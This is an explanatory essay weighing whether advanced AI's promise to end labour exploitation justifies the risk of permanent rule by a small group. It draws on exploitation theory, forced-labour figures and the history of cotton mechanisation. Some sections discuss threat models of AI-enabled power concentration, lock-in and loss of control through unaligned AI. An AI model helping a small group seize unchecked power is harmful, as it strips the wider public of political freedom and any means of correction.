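# Whether the risk of rule by a small group through advanced AI is worth accepting in order to end mass labour exploitation

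## The question and the arguments on each side

Advanced AI is artificial intelligence that, with robots, can do nearly all human work, mental and physical, at least as well and as cheaply as people. A country that had it could reach full automation, in which production no longer needs human labour. Many people hope that this would end labour exploitation, which means taking unfair advantage of people through their work. If a machine picks tomatoes for less, a farmer has no reason to cheat or threaten pickers. But the same machines might let a small group rule everybody else, because the group would no longer need other people to work, fight or agree. Whether the hope is worth the risk is partly a question of fact, about whether the machines would have either effect, and partly a question of values, about how to weigh the end of exploitation against a loss of political freedom that might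 be permanent.

Nobody has built advanced AI yet, but AI is much closer to doing all mental work than all physical work. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) cites measurements in which the length of the tasks that AI systems could finish alone grew from 30 seconds in March 2023 to 15 minutes in February 2025. By late 2026 the best systems often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Robots are well behind. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, bases his promises of plenty on the company's robots, which entered production only in October 2026, according to *Meet Elon Musk's AI version of universal basic income* (Gioino, 2026). Forecasts of when AI will be able to do all human work vary widely. *Extreme power concentration*, a briefing from the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, quotes a survey in which leading AI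 researchers gave even odds that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, but all human occupations only by 2116. These are almost the same question, so a gap of almost seventy years suggests that the researchers were mostly guessing. They also answered before the latest jump in what AI can do.

### An old hope

The hope that machines would free people from toil goes back more than two thousand years and is usually credited to Aristotle, though he did not want to free anyone. In *Politics*, he imagined tools that did their own work, like the self-moving tripods that the god Hephaestus made in the old poems. If a shuttle could weave with no hand to guide it, he wrote, "chief workmen would not want servants, nor masters slaves" ("want" here means "need"). He meant this to explain why households do need slaves, and he went on to argue that some people are slaves by nature. His sentence is about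 the masters, and he did not ask what would happen to the slaves once nobody needed them. Much of the present disagreement is about that question.

In *The Soul of Man under Socialism* (1891), Oscar Wilde argued that machines should do unpleasant work such as mining and stoking steamers. He thought that talk about the dignity of manual labour was mostly nonsense, and that sweeping a slushy crossing for eight hours in an east wind was a disgusting way to spend a day. He agreed with the Greeks that "civilisation requires slaves", but wanted machines to take the slaves' place. He also saw a danger in private ownership of the machines. If one man owns a machine that does the work of five hundred, the five hundred lose their jobs, go hungry and turn to theft, while the owner keeps everything the machine makes. If the machine were "the property of all", everyone would gain. Wilde had no doubt that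 common ownership was coming, but he was rather vague about how it would come about.

John Maynard Keynes trusted compound interest instead. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), written as the Depression set in, he predicted that living standards in progressive countries would be four to eight times as high within a century. He called unemployment from labour-saving inventions "only a temporary phase of maladjustment". He suggested a fifteen-hour week, mainly because he thought people would be unhappy with no work at all. He worried that people who had trained for generations to strive might have a sort of collective nervous breakdown once they could stop. Growth roughly matched his prediction, but the fifteen-hour week never arrived. Robert Skidelsky, Keynes's biographer, pointed out in Project Syndicate's *Labor’s Paradise Lost* (2012) that working hours stopped falling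 in the 1980s and that the well-off took most of the productivity gains after that.

Aaron Bastani's *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019) updates Wilde's argument with newer technology. Bastani argues that automation, solar power, asteroid mining and gene editing will push the cost of food, healthcare and housing towards zero, and that capitalism cannot survive this because it depends on scarcity. His argument relies on an analogy with information. A computer can copy a file endlessly for nothing, so the file's price tends towards zero, and Bastani expects patents and copyright to give way under the pressure. In a fairly friendly review, *Aaron Bastani, ‘Fully Automated Luxury Communism’*, Featherstone asks why elites who profit from limiting access to this abundance would hand it over, when by Bastani's own account the laws they need to limit it already exist. Late in the book Bastani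 does say that the outcome depends on political will, but Featherstone concludes that he has no real theory of power, which seems right and is also true of Wilde.

### Rulers who need nobody

Rule by a few means a state in which a very small group makes all the important decisions and nobody else can check or remove it. History has plenty of dictators who came close to the first part. The second part has been harder, because a ruler depends on people who might stop obeying. Somebody has to dig the coal, pay the taxes and carry the rifles. The power that people have over rulers and owners for this reason is their leverage: miners can strike, and soldiers can refuse to fire on the miners. Even a secret project takes a crowd. 80,000 Hours gives the example of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs and at its peak employed 130,000 people. (Most of them had no idea what they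 were building, so it is not a perfect example of needing people's consent. It is a good one of needing people.)

Advanced AI could end that dependence. According to the same briefing, if machines did all the economic and military work, people would have no valuable labour to withhold and no force that a ruler need fear, so "strikes and uprisings won't have any bite". Revolution would then be impossible, however much the public hated its rulers. An arrangement that people cannot change from within, or can change only with great difficulty, is usually called lock-in. Lock-in makes this risk different in kind from the ordinary risk of bad government, because people under an ordinary dictator can wait for him to die, bargain with him or overthrow him.

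### The argument in six steps

The case for accepting the risk anyway goes like this:

1. Labour exploitation is a vast harm, and it is happening now.
2. Advanced AI would end it.
3. The same AI might bring rule by a few.
4. The expected gain outweighs the expected loss, where "expected" means that each outcome counts in proportion to how likely it is.
5. No safer route offers the same gain.
6. Those who decide are entitled to take the risk for others.

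Therefore they should go ahead.

The third premise is a concession, so the case for going ahead gets stronger if it is false. The other five must all be true, and they are very different kinds of claim. The second is mostly economics, the fourth needs both a forecast and a view about what freedom is worth, and the sixth is about legitimacy, which would still have to be settled even if all the other premises were certain.

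Few of the well-known people who want to press on make this whole argument. According to Fore (2026), in *Elon Musk says money might ‘not even matter’ in the future*, Musk expects humanoid robots to bring an "age of abundance". He also promises a "universal epic income" within five to ten years, though Gioino notes that he has not explained who would pay for it. The investor Marc Andreessen also foresees a golden age of abundance, according to *My cover story in Jacobin* (2024). Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, say that full automation would make wages collapse but leave most people vastly better off, because people would live on investments and state payments. They want it as soon as possible, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply to Mechanize, the company they run, which works on automating labour. All of them predict a better future, but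 none really argues that it would justify risking tyranny.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom does argue for taking a terrible risk. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every domain, to dangerous surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. But in his basic model the catastrophe is that everybody is killed, and the main benefit is a much longer life. So anyone making the six-step argument has to combine the benefit claimed by people like Barnett with Bostrom's willingness to take the risk, and then check that the two are still compatible when the danger is subjection rather than death.

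### Who rejects which step

Hardly anyone denies the first premise outright, but people disagree about how many people are exploited. Someone who thinks that a bad job freely taken wrongs nobody will count little besides forced labour, which is work done under threat of a penalty, but that still includes tens of millions of people. A Marxist will count most of the world's wage earners.

Critics doubt the second premise, that advanced AI would end exploitation, for different reasons. Some expect human work to survive. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* points to "human-intrinsic" goods, such as a concert, where the audience pays partly because people are playing. Musk himself said after a White House summit on AI that jobs would evolve rather than disappear (Kanchwala 2026, *'Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance'*). If so, bad jobs could presumably survive in new forms.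 Other critics accept that the jobs will disappear but ask who will get the money. In the *New Yorker* in January 2026, John Cassidy raised the possibility that the benefits will go largely to the corporations and investors that own the technology.

People deny the third premise, that AI might bring rule by a few, for opposite reasons. Barnett and colleagues think the rich have only modest influence over politics, because otherwise they would have abolished progressive taxes and large welfare budgets long ago. This is a fair point about the last hundred years but a weaker one about full automation, because the governments that kept those taxes and budgets all needed their citizens to work and pay taxes. The people whom Amadori and colleagues group under the "extinction doctrine" think that nobody would rule through superintelligence because nobody would control it. Rule by a few requires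 alignment, meaning that an AI system reliably does what those in charge of it intend, and these critics do not expect to get it in time. They expect a worse disaster than rule by a few. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the best-known of them, want a global ban on advanced AI, as Bostrom reports.

Those who refuse the bargain because of the risk of tyranny dispute the fourth premise, about gain and loss. 80,000 Hours ranks extreme concentration of power among the world's most pressing problems, arguing that unchecked rulers have committed many of the worst atrocities in history and that rulers who gained power through AI might never lose it. It acknowledges that people could be materially far better off under such rulers than the very richest are today, if the rulers chose to allow it, but does not find this very reassuring.

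Others think the dilemma is false because they reject the fifth premise, that no safer route exists. The same briefing lists steps that companies and governments could take now, such as auditing AI systems for secret loyalties and giving many parties access to the best ones. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, according to the summary of his views in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. Such a deal might still allow less capable machines that do the drudgery, and if it did, accepting the risk of rule by a small group would be hard to defend.

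The sixth premise deserves more discussion than it gets. A patient who chooses dangerous surgery risks his own life, but here a few companies and governments would be choosing for eight billion people. In *Full speed ahead*, the statistician Olle Haggstrom, who is 58, writes that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has more influence than just about anyone on whether Haggstrom lives to be 65. He calls Amodei's and Bostrom's arguments for acceleration "abhorrent". Haggstrom fears extinction, but someone who feared dictatorship could make the same complaint.

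### Whether the gain and the risk come together

The end of exploitation and the danger of rule by a few are separate things, though the six-step argument treats them as inseparable. One can find or imagine cases with both, with neither, or with only one of the two.

| | Many people share power | A few hold all the power |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation continues | The city that Aristotle describes: free citizens govern as equals while slaves do the work | Russia before 1861: an autocratic tsar, and serfs whom the law tied to their landlords |
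| Exploitation ends | The machine that Wilde wanted to make "the property of all" | The rich but powerless public that 80,000 Hours thinks possible, if its rulers allow it |

The present world is in the top row, somewhere between the two columns. According to 80,000 Hours, over two billion people live in electoral democracies and almost six billion live in countries without free and fair elections. A garment worker in one of the latter would lose less politically than people in democracies might think, although her present rulers can still lose power.

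The trade makes sense only if ending mass labour exploitation requires running a risk of rule by a small group. There is a decent reason to think that it does. Exploitation would end because owners no longer needed workers, and rulers who no longer needed their subjects would be safe for the same reason. But not being needed only takes away people's leverage. Whether a few then hold all the power also depends on who owns and commands the machines, and law and politics can still settle that, at least until lock-in. If a society can end exploitation without running that risk, the fifth premise is false.

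AI could also increase the risk of rule by a small group without reducing labour exploitation. Much of the worst work is physical, such as picking, sewing, fishing and cleaning, and AI is furthest behind in physical work. Systems that can watch a population and run a bureaucracy might arrive well before robots that can do these jobs, in which case the risk would come first and the gain later, or never.

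Wilde's five hundred hungry men are hard to classify. They are not exploited, because nobody employs them. They are excluded, because people who do not need their work keep them from the things they need. Strictly speaking, they belong in the bottom row, which was meant to be the good one, unless exploitation includes more than how an employer treats a worker.

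## What labour exploitation is and how much of it there is

The owner of the machine gives Wilde's five hundred men nothing and wants nothing from them. Most philosophers would say that he may wrong them but does not exploit them, because an exploiter has to gain something from the victim. Most also agree that the gain has to be unfair, but they disagree about what makes it unfair, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001). The number of people that supporters of going ahead can claim to help depends on what counts as unfair.

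Hard labour, poverty and forced labour often go with exploitation, but they are different things. A man who builds his own house by hand works hard, and nobody takes advantage of him. A farmer with bad soil may be destitute although nobody profits from it. Forced labour is nearly always exploitative, but a prison governor who makes inmates dig holes and fill them in again gains nothing from their work. And much of what people call exploitation involves workers who are free to leave and do not want to. (Philosophers spend most of their time on these workers, because it is easy to explain what is wrong with slavery.)

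### Four accounts

Karl Marx argued that capitalists exploit workers because part of the working day is in effect unpaid. Suppose that a worker's shift lasts twelve hours, and that the goods she can buy with her wage took six hours to make. She in effect works six hours for herself and six for the owner without pay. Marx defined the rate of exploitation as S/V, where S is the value she produces in the unpaid hours and V is the value of her wage, so here the rate is 100%. A medieval serf could see the split because he spent some of his time on the lord's land and some on his own, but wages hide it. Marx thought that workers accept the arrangement because capitalists own the factories and the alternative is to starve.

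Marx relied on the labour theory of value, which holds that the value of a thing depends on the labour needed to make it. Economists largely gave up this theory after the 1870s. Among other problems, it seems to imply that businesses with many workers and few machines earn the highest rates of profit, which is false. The philosopher G. A. Cohen tried to defend the charge of exploitation without the theory. He argued that Marx needed only the claim that workers make the things that have value and capitalists take some of them. This is an improvement, but a tax that supports children and the sick also takes some of what workers make, and few Marxists want to call that exploitation.

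John Roemer, an economist, thought that Marx had looked too closely at the factory and not enough at who owned it. His test asks what would happen if one group left society. In the case of capitalism, owners exploit workers if all of these are true:

1. The workers would be better off if they left with an equal share of society's property.
2. The owners would be worse off if the workers did so.
3. The owners dominate the workers.
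4. The owners would be worse off if they themselves left, even with everything they now own.

Roemer included domination because of strange counterexamples. In one, by Jon Elster, a puritan group works hard only because it enjoys the sight of lazy neighbours whom it believes to be damned. The neighbours would be happier if they left and the puritans would be worse off, but this is hardly exploitation. Roemer admitted that he had no clear account of what domination is. A more serious objection is that exploitation does not seem to require a background of unequal property. Matt Zwolinski imagines someone stranded in the desert through her own poor planning, whose rescuer demands everything she owns. The rescuer exploits her even though nobody had robbed her beforehand.

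Alan Wertheimer's account handles that case well because it is based on the terms of the deal. Wertheimer defines a fair price as what a thing would fetch in a competitive market where neither side took special advantage of the other's ignorance or desperation. John Locke argued similarly in 1661 that if anchors usually sell for 100 pounds, it is unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress 5,000. The captain still gains by paying, since otherwise he loses the ship. So a person can benefit from a deal and still have a legitimate complaint about it, and many people think this is true of bad jobs.

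The main difficulty is deciding which kinds of pressure make a price unfair. Someone who forgot her lunch will pay more for a sandwich, and the seller does her no wrong. If a thief took her lunch, the answer is less obvious. Sorting these cases seems to require a theory of justice, and the market price then plays little part in the judgement. The competitive wage can also be very low, as when millions of people with no land and no schooling want factory jobs, yet it is not exploitative by Wertheimer's test. He accepted that a non-exploitative price might still be unjust, all things considered.

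Nicholas Vrousalis's *How exploiters dominate* defines exploitation as domination for self-enrichment, or "a dividend of servitude", whether or not the price is fair. The exploiter uses power over someone to get them to work, and grows richer as a result. On this account, a generous wage does not end the exploitation, just as kind treatment by a master does not turn a slave into an employee. Richard Arneson objects with another sandwich example. A seller who profits from a customer's hunger has a kind of power over her, but if the price is normal, it is hard to see what the seller has done wrong. The natural reply is that the customer can go to another shop, so the seller does not really dominate her. But the account then needs a line between domination and ordinary bargaining, and it is not obvious where that line falls for someone choosing between two employers.

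Ordinary people seem to include both elements in their idea of exploitation. Benjamin Ferguson, in *The Left and Right Share a Moral Theory of Exploitation*, reports a study in which people across the political spectrum understood exploitation similarly, as "the unjust use of power to secure unequal outcomes". This suggests that the political argument is mostly about which jobs fit that description, though it does not settle the philosophical question of what exploitation is.

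### Four workers

The accounts differ on which of these four people are exploited. The first is a miner who earns three times the average wage and could find another job next week. The second is a woman at a brick kiln who accepted an advance from the owner and may not leave until she has repaid it, and the owner keeps the books so that she never will. The third sews shirts in a sweatshop for low pay and long hours, and prefers this to the farm she left. The fourth has given up paid work to look after her husband's mother for nothing.

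| | Marx | Roemer | Wertheimer | Vrousalis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-paid miner | Yes | Probably not | No | Doubtful |
| Bonded kiln worker | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Willing sweatshop worker | Yes | Yes | Only if the employer has little competition | Yes |
| Unpaid family carer | No | Depends on why she cannot leave | Unclear | Yes, if her family uses her dependence to make her do it |

Marx counts the miner as exploited as long as the company profits from his work, however much it pays him. But some later Marxists call people exploited if they work more hours than it took to make the things they consume. By that definition the miner may well be an exploiter, because his wages can buy a great deal of other people's time. By Roemer's test the company probably isn't exploiting him, because an equal share of society's property might not make up for losing such a good wage. Vrousalis's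 account is harder to apply. In *How exploiters dominate* he argues that capitalism makes workers choose between "dominated work and no work", which seems to include miners, but this miner is about as free to refuse as an employee can be.

All four accounts count the kiln worker as exploited. She would be better off if she left with nothing but her ability to work. Roemer calls this feudal exploitation, because a serf was in the same position. The sweatshop worker would not be better off if she left with only what she has, because she would be back on the farm.

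Her case is the hardest for critics of exploitation. Suppose a foreign company has every right not to open a factory in her town, but if it opens one, she and the company both gain and nobody else loses. According to what philosophers call the non-worseness claim, opening the factory cannot then be morally worse than not opening it. Most theorists of exploitation reject this claim. But one can also accept it and conclude that companies that stay out of poor countries behave worse than people think, which seems at least as plausible as excusing the sweatshop.

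The carer does not fit any of these accounts well. She sells nothing to a capitalist, so Marx's formula does not cover her. Wertheimer's benchmark, the market price, exists for a day's nursing, but people do not usually put a price on looking after a relative, and many would take offence at an offer of payment. Ruth Sample and other feminists have argued that traditional marriage can be exploitative because it takes advantage of inequality between men and women. Vrousalis's *Exploitation as Domination* places patriarchy in the same lineage as slavery and serfdom. No official estimate of forced labour would include her unless somebody was threatening her.

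### When nobody needs you

The economist Joan Robinson wrote in *Economic Philosophy* (1962) that working for capitalists who exploit you is miserable, but "nothing compared to the misery of not being exploited at all". Jim Devine pointed out on an economists' mailing list that this line, often quoted as a comment on unemployment, was an attack on Marx's theory of value. Workers in South-East Asia and the Caribbean were volunteering for capitalist jobs, and Robinson found it confusing to call something exploitation if people were happier with it than without it. Robinson's own definition, which was closer to Wertheimer's, was that employers exploit workers when they pay them less than the value of what an extra worker adds to output.

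Whatever she meant by it, her remark is still a good point about unemployment, but it does not show that exploitation is harmless. The sweatshop worker can prefer her job to the farm and still deserve better terms, much as Locke's captain can be glad to get the anchor and still be angry about the price.

The sociologist Erik Olin Wright gives the more useful version of the distinction in *Foundations of Class Analysis in the Marxist Tradition*. In his account, exploitation has three parts. The exploiters are better off because the exploited are worse off. This happens because the exploited are shut out from some productive resource, such as land. The exploiters use that exclusion to take the fruits of the others' work. If only the last part is missing, Wright calls the result "nonexploitative economic oppression". A simpler word for it is exclusion. The privileged group still gains from keeping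 other people off the land, but it does not need their labour.

Wright's example is the treatment of indigenous people by European settlers, who took their land in both North America and South Africa. In South Africa the settlers then depended on indigenous people's labour, first as tenant farmers and farm labourers and later as mineworkers. Settlers in North America did not depend on indigenous labour, and Wright argues that this is why they could respond to resistance with genocide. He recalls the nineteenth-century American saying that the only good Indian was a dead one, and notes that nobody ever said the same of workers, because employers need workers alive even if they want them to be obedient.

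Exploitation is bad for workers, but it gives them some leverage because the exploiter needs their effort. Workers control how hard they work because they are "conscious agents, not robots", as Wright puts it, so an exploiter has to pay for supervisors and surveillance to get effort out of them. People whose labour nobody needs cannot impose these costs. Ending exploitation is therefore an ambiguous goal, since a group can stop being exploited either by getting a fair deal or by becoming useless to its exploiters.

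### How many people

The narrowest count covers only forced labour. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, has since 1930 defined this as work that a person is made to do "under the menace of any penalty" and has not offered to do voluntarily. *Global Estimates of Modern Slavery*, by the human rights group Walk Free, the ILO and the International Organization for Migration (IOM), estimates that 27.6 million people were in forced labour on any given day in 2021. Another 22 million were in forced marriages, which brings the total for "modern slavery" to 49.6 million. These are still the standard figures, and *Trafficking and Modern Slavery* (Westerby, 2026) used the total of about 50 million in August 2026.

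Private employers and criminals impose 86% of forced labour, including forced commercial sex, which makes up 23% of the total, according to the magazine Down To Earth. States impose the other 14%, which affects 3.9 million people. Over half of all victims, 15.1 million people, are in Asia and the Pacific. Worldwide, 3.3 million victims are children. UN News' *50 million people in modern slavery* (2022) reports that migrant workers are more than three times as likely as other adult workers to be in forced labour. This is probably in part because some employers hold migrants' passports, which makes it hard for them to leave.

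RESPECT's *Global Facts and Figures on Forced Labour* (2022) sets out two criteria that a job must meet to count as forced labour in these figures. The worker must not have freely taken the job or accepted its conditions, and somebody must use a penalty or the threat of one to make her work or stop her leaving. The kiln worker's job meets both criteria, but the sweatshop worker's meets neither, however little she earns.

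The estimate comes mainly from household surveys in 68 countries, with interviews of 77,914 people. It also draws on anonymous case records of trafficking victims whom the IOM and its partners had helped. This is a serious effort to count something that criminals hide, but the true number could be a good deal higher or lower. At the estimated rate of about 3.5 in every thousand people, a random sample of that size would contain fewer than 300 people in forced labour on the day of the interview. Household surveys presumably also miss many people who live elsewhere, such as men on fishing boats.

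Forced labour rose by 2.7 million people between the 2016 and 2021 estimates, according to Freedom Collaborative's *The number of people in modern slavery has increased to 50 million*, but much of that increase is population growth. The rate was already 3.4 per thousand in 2016.

*Profits and poverty*, a report for the ILO by Francavilla, Lyon and De Cock (2024), estimates that forced labour in the private economy produces profits of 236 billion dollars a year, which it treats as wages stolen from the workers. According to the ILO's summary of the report (2024), these profits have risen 37% since 2014, because there were more victims and each one brought in more, now close to 10,000 dollars a year. Sexual exploitation produces the largest share. Statista (2024) notes that the total leaves out recruitment fees and unpaid taxes, so the full gains are larger.

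Two other figures often appear in this argument, but neither is a count of exploitation. The ILO and UNICEF, the UN children's agency, estimated that 138 million children were in child labour in 2024. Many of them work on their own families' farms, and poverty usually explains this better than exploitation does. The ILO also attributes about 2.9 million deaths a year to work, most of them from disease. These include the deaths of well-paid miners and self-employed farmers. The two figures can't be added to each other or to the estimate of forced labour, because the same person can be counted more than once. A child in forced labour would be included in the estimates of both forced labour and child labour, and also in the deaths if the work killed her.

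Nobody has a comparable estimate for the broader accounts. Marx's account would include most of the world's wage earners. To apply Wertheimer's, researchers would have to estimate what each worker would earn in a hypothetical market, and to apply Vrousalis's, they would have to find out who has power over whom. A defender of the six-step argument can therefore say with some confidence that forced labour harms tens of millions of people. The claim that exploitation harms billions depends much more on philosophy. It also covers milder wrongs, so a defender who uses Marx's definition to get a large number can't assume that every case is as bad as the brick kiln.

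### What it would mean to end it

Forced labour would end when nobody worked under threat, and police, courts and labour inspectors could in principle achieve that without new machines. The other accounts of exploitation set different goals, and full automation would meet some of them so easily that meeting them may not be enough.

On Marx's account, full automation would end exploitation because nobody would work, and so nobody would work unpaid hours. This would be true whoever owned the machines, and even if people went hungry. The rate of exploitation, which is unpaid labour divided by paid labour, would be undefined because there would be no paid labour. Marx would hardly have been satisfied with this, since he wanted workers to control production.

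By Roemer's full definition, a few families who owned all the machines and needed nobody else would exploit no one. They would meet his other conditions, because everybody else would be better off with an equal share of the machines, the families would lose by that division, and the families would dominate everybody else. But Roemer also requires that exploiters would lose by leaving with what they own, and these families would be no worse off. He added that requirement to make sure that exploiters gain at other people's expense. Without it, the families would count as exploiters until people shared the machines much more equally. The definition without that requirement seems the better standard for judging an automated economy, even if it stretches the word "exploitation".

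For Wertheimer, ending labour exploitation means that nobody sells work on unfair terms. Full automation would achieve this if nobody sold work at all. But if some human jobs remained, people with no other income would bargain for them from a very weak position. Owners could also overcharge desperate people for food or housing, which Wertheimer would call exploitation, though not of their labour.

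On Vrousalis's account, exploitation ends when nobody uses power over others to get rich from their work. Owners with good robots would have little reason to do so, although some might still like to have human servants. They could stop exploiting people and keep all of their power. Other people would then still be dominated, meaning subject to someone else's unchecked power, which is a political wrong even when nobody makes money from it.

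People who would risk rule by a few to end exploitation presumably want something better for workers than no longer being needed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher Allen Wood's distinction between two ways a government can deal with exploitation. It can forbid the exploitative deal, or it can give vulnerable people enough resources that they no longer have to accept it. The second is much closer to what the sweatshop worker needs, and automation could help by making those resources cheaper. But someone would still have to provide them, and a society serious about this goal would have to feed people like the five hundred men in Wilde's example, who lose their jobs to a machine.

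## Whether machines that replace labour end exploitation

The owner in Wilde's example can dismiss five hundred men because his machine does everything they did. Most machines do only part of a job, and employers may then want more people to do the rest. So the second premise of the six-step argument, that advanced AI would end labour exploitation, does not follow from machines replacing workers.

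The total labour an industry uses is the hours needed per unit of output multiplied by the number of units. A new machine reduces the hours per unit, but it also makes the product cheaper, which usually increases the number of units sold. Suppose a bale of cotton takes 60 hours to grow and pick and 40 hours to clean, and a new machine does all the cleaning, so the hours per bale fall from 100 to 60. If planters who use slave labour then sell twice as many bales, they need 120 hours of it for every 100 they needed before, so the machine has increased the demand for slaves.

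### The cotton gin

In 1794 Eli Whitney patented a cotton gin, a machine that pulled the sticky seeds out of the only variety of cotton that grew inland in the American South. He told his father that one man and a horse could do more with it than fifty men with the old machines. According to the National Archives' *Eli Whitney's Patent for the Cotton Gin*, the gin reduced the work of removing seeds, but people still had to grow and pick the cotton, and the crop became so profitable that planters wanted much more land and many more slaves. Output of raw cotton doubled every decade after 1800. There were six slave states in 1790 and fifteen in 1860.

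The enslaved population grew from 697,621 to 3,953,760 over the same seventy years, according to the American Social History Project's *Background Information on Slavery in the U.S.* The gin did not cause all of that growth, since most of it came from births and the population would presumably have grown anyway. The gin's effect is clearer in the forced move of about a million slaves from the coast to newer cotton land in places like Alabama, where they worked on larger plantations under a harsher routine.

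Other inventions, including spinning machines and steamboats, had a similar effect. Olmstead and Rhode's *Cotton Pickin* adds new varieties of cotton to the list. These improved yields and made picking more efficient, but did not free the slaves who did the picking.

### Scarcity, force and somewhere to go

When employers want more free workers, wages normally go up. In *The Causes of Slavery* (1969), the economist Evsey Domar tried to explain why the same demand can lead to slavery instead. He argued that a farming society can have any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work, but never all three. If land is free, a peasant can keep everything he grows on his own farm, so a landlord would have to pay him that much to hire him and would have nothing left. A government that wants a class of idle landlords therefore has to stop the peasants from leaving.

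Domar took the idea from Russia, where the state needed landlords to serve as soldiers while its conquests kept opening new land that peasants could flee to. Russian peasants were free before 1550 and serfs a hundred years later. The theory explains England less well. The Black Death made labour very scarce there after 1348, yet serfdom did not come back, and Domar admitted that his hypothesis was of little value in explaining why.

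Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, built a model that can produce both results. An employer decides how much effort to get from a worker and how much to spend on "guns", which stands for everything from armed guards to confiscating identity papers. The worker can run away, which is worth *u* − *g* to her, where *u* is what she could get elsewhere and *g* is the harm the employer can do her as she leaves. The more harm he can do, the less he has to pay her to stay.

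He pays her only when the work succeeds, which happens with probability *a*, and *a* is higher the harder she works. One more unit of guns saves him one unit of pay each time he would have paid, so on average it saves him *a*. He keeps buying guns until the last unit costs as much as it saves:

*η* × *χ*′(*g*) = *a*

Here *χ*′(*g*) is how fast the cost of guns rises as the employer buys more, and *η* is high where law or custom makes coercion expensive. In the simplest case, where *χ*(*g*) is *g*²/2, the condition becomes *g* = *a*/*η*. Suppose *η* is 0.1 and the worker's outside option is worth 10. If the employer wants effort of 0.5, he chooses guns of 5 and she is left with 5. If the price of cotton rises and he now wants effort of 0.8, he chooses guns of 8 and she is left with 2. Greater demand for her work has made her worse off, so in this model a coerced worker does better under a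 less productive employer.

Better alternatives elsewhere for workers have the opposite effect, because employers must spend more to extract effort and gain less from buying guns. Scarce labour therefore both encourages force, by raising the price of what workers make, and discourages it, by raising the wages they could earn elsewhere. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that the second effect was stronger in western Europe after the plague, when serfs could escape to towns. Eastern Europe had fewer and weaker towns, and its landlords were selling grain to eager western buyers, so the same shortage of people led to more serfdom there.

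Klein and Ogilvie (2018), in *Labour scarcity and labour coercion*, tested this on 11,670 serf villages in eighteenth-century Bohemia, now part of the Czech Republic. In most of these villages, 10% more land per household went with roughly 2 to 3.4% more forced labour for the landlord by people working without animals, and 5 to 10% more by people working with them. A nearby town might have offered serfs an escape, but it made almost no difference, partly because Bohemian townspeople restricted the crafts from which serfs might have earned a living.

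Technical progress won't necessarily make slavery unprofitable, though many people used to assume it would because free workers are better motivated. Domar pointed out that an owner compares the extra output from free workers with their extra pay. Suppose a free worker produces 100 and earns 70, while a slave produces 80 and costs 30 to keep. Freeing the slave would raise output by 20 but labour costs by 40, so the owner keeps the slave. Progress may raise both the extra output and the extra pay, and nobody can tell in advance which will rise faster.

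Domar thought that slavery was more certain to end in a society with no progress. As the population grows, wages fall until a free labourer costs hardly more than a slave and is less trouble. Owning people then has no advantage, and slaves "become free provided they stay poor", while the landlords live comfortably on rent. Cheap robots would be a bit like a huge increase in the number of workers, so this may be the closest historical theory to what supporters of full automation expect. But the process it describes ends slavery without raising the wages of the people freed.

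### The cotton picker

After the Second World War, machines took over cotton picking, the work that the gin had left to slaves and later to their descendants. By then many pickers were sharecroppers, families who farmed a landlord's land in return for part of the crop. International Harvester began selling mechanical pickers in 1948. Machines harvested 10% of American cotton by 1951 and 90% about sixteen years later, according to Heinicke and Grove's *Machinery Has Completely Taken Over* (2008). By 1970 most of the South's rural workforce had gone.

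Historians disagree about whether the mechanical cotton picker drove workers off the land. Holley (2000), in *The Second Great Emancipation*, argues that it did not, and that it let cotton farming continue after the plantation era. An earlier analysis by Willis Peterson and Yoav Kislev attributed 79% of the fall in hand picking to good factory wages elsewhere. Using better data, Grove and Heinicke (2003), in *Better Opportunities or Worse?*, found instead that factory wages drew some people away, but that the main cause was a collapse in demand for pickers as growers bought machines and the government cut the acreage planted with cotton.

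Their simplest and most convincing evidence is that pay for picking fell by 31% in real terms between 1949 and 1964. If workers had been leaving faster than the work disappeared, growers would have had to pay more to keep them. Mae Bertha Carter, who lived through the change, remembered it as "the time we was told to leave the farm".

The picker could not end the old system by itself. Until the late 1950s, people still had to thin and weed the crop by hand, so a planter with many machines might still want families on his land for part of the year. Planters stopped needing these families only when weedkillers made that work unnecessary too.

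There is a good argument that this helped poor southerners in the end. *Paternalism in Agricultural Labor Contracts in the U.S. South* (Alston and Ferrie, 1993) argues that big landowners had used their political power to keep welfare programmes out of the region, because workers who could get help from the government would depend less on their landlords. Once machines picked the cotton, landowners had much less reason to object. Employers gain nothing by keeping people poor once they stop needing cheap labour, and the South's experience is probably the best historical evidence for the second premise.

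But the government that subsidised mechanisation rejected petitions for help with retraining or moving, as Grove and Heinicke note. Many of those who left could at least look for factory jobs in northern cities, whereas full automation would eliminate factory jobs too.

### What full automation would change

Under full automation, production requires no human labour, however much output grows. It therefore could not repeat the effect of the cotton gin, which made pickers more valuable because cotton still had to be picked and no machine could do it. If robots grow, pick, clean, spin and sew, and also build and repair the robots, no human task remains for the machines to make more valuable.

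Automation also weakens the incentive to coerce workers. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, an employer uses force because the worker's effort produces something valuable. When robots make the same thing for less, its price falls, and eventually a captive's work no longer covers the cost of her food and guards.

Advanced AI does human work "as cheaply as people", but the cost of people's labour varies widely, so how cheap a robot must be depends on whom it competes with. Giving a captive two dollars' worth of food for a twelve-hour day costs about 17 cents an hour. A robot could cost less than every free worker in the world and still cost more than a captive who gets little besides food.

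Some forced labour also has little to do with the cost of producing things. Forced commercial sex and work imposed by states account for about ten million people, over a third of the total. Some buyers of sex might accept a machine, but others would not, and a government that uses forced labour to punish its opponents could continue even if the work were worthless. So even at its strongest, the second premise can be applied with confidence to only about two thirds of forced labour.

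### Why the worst paid may be last

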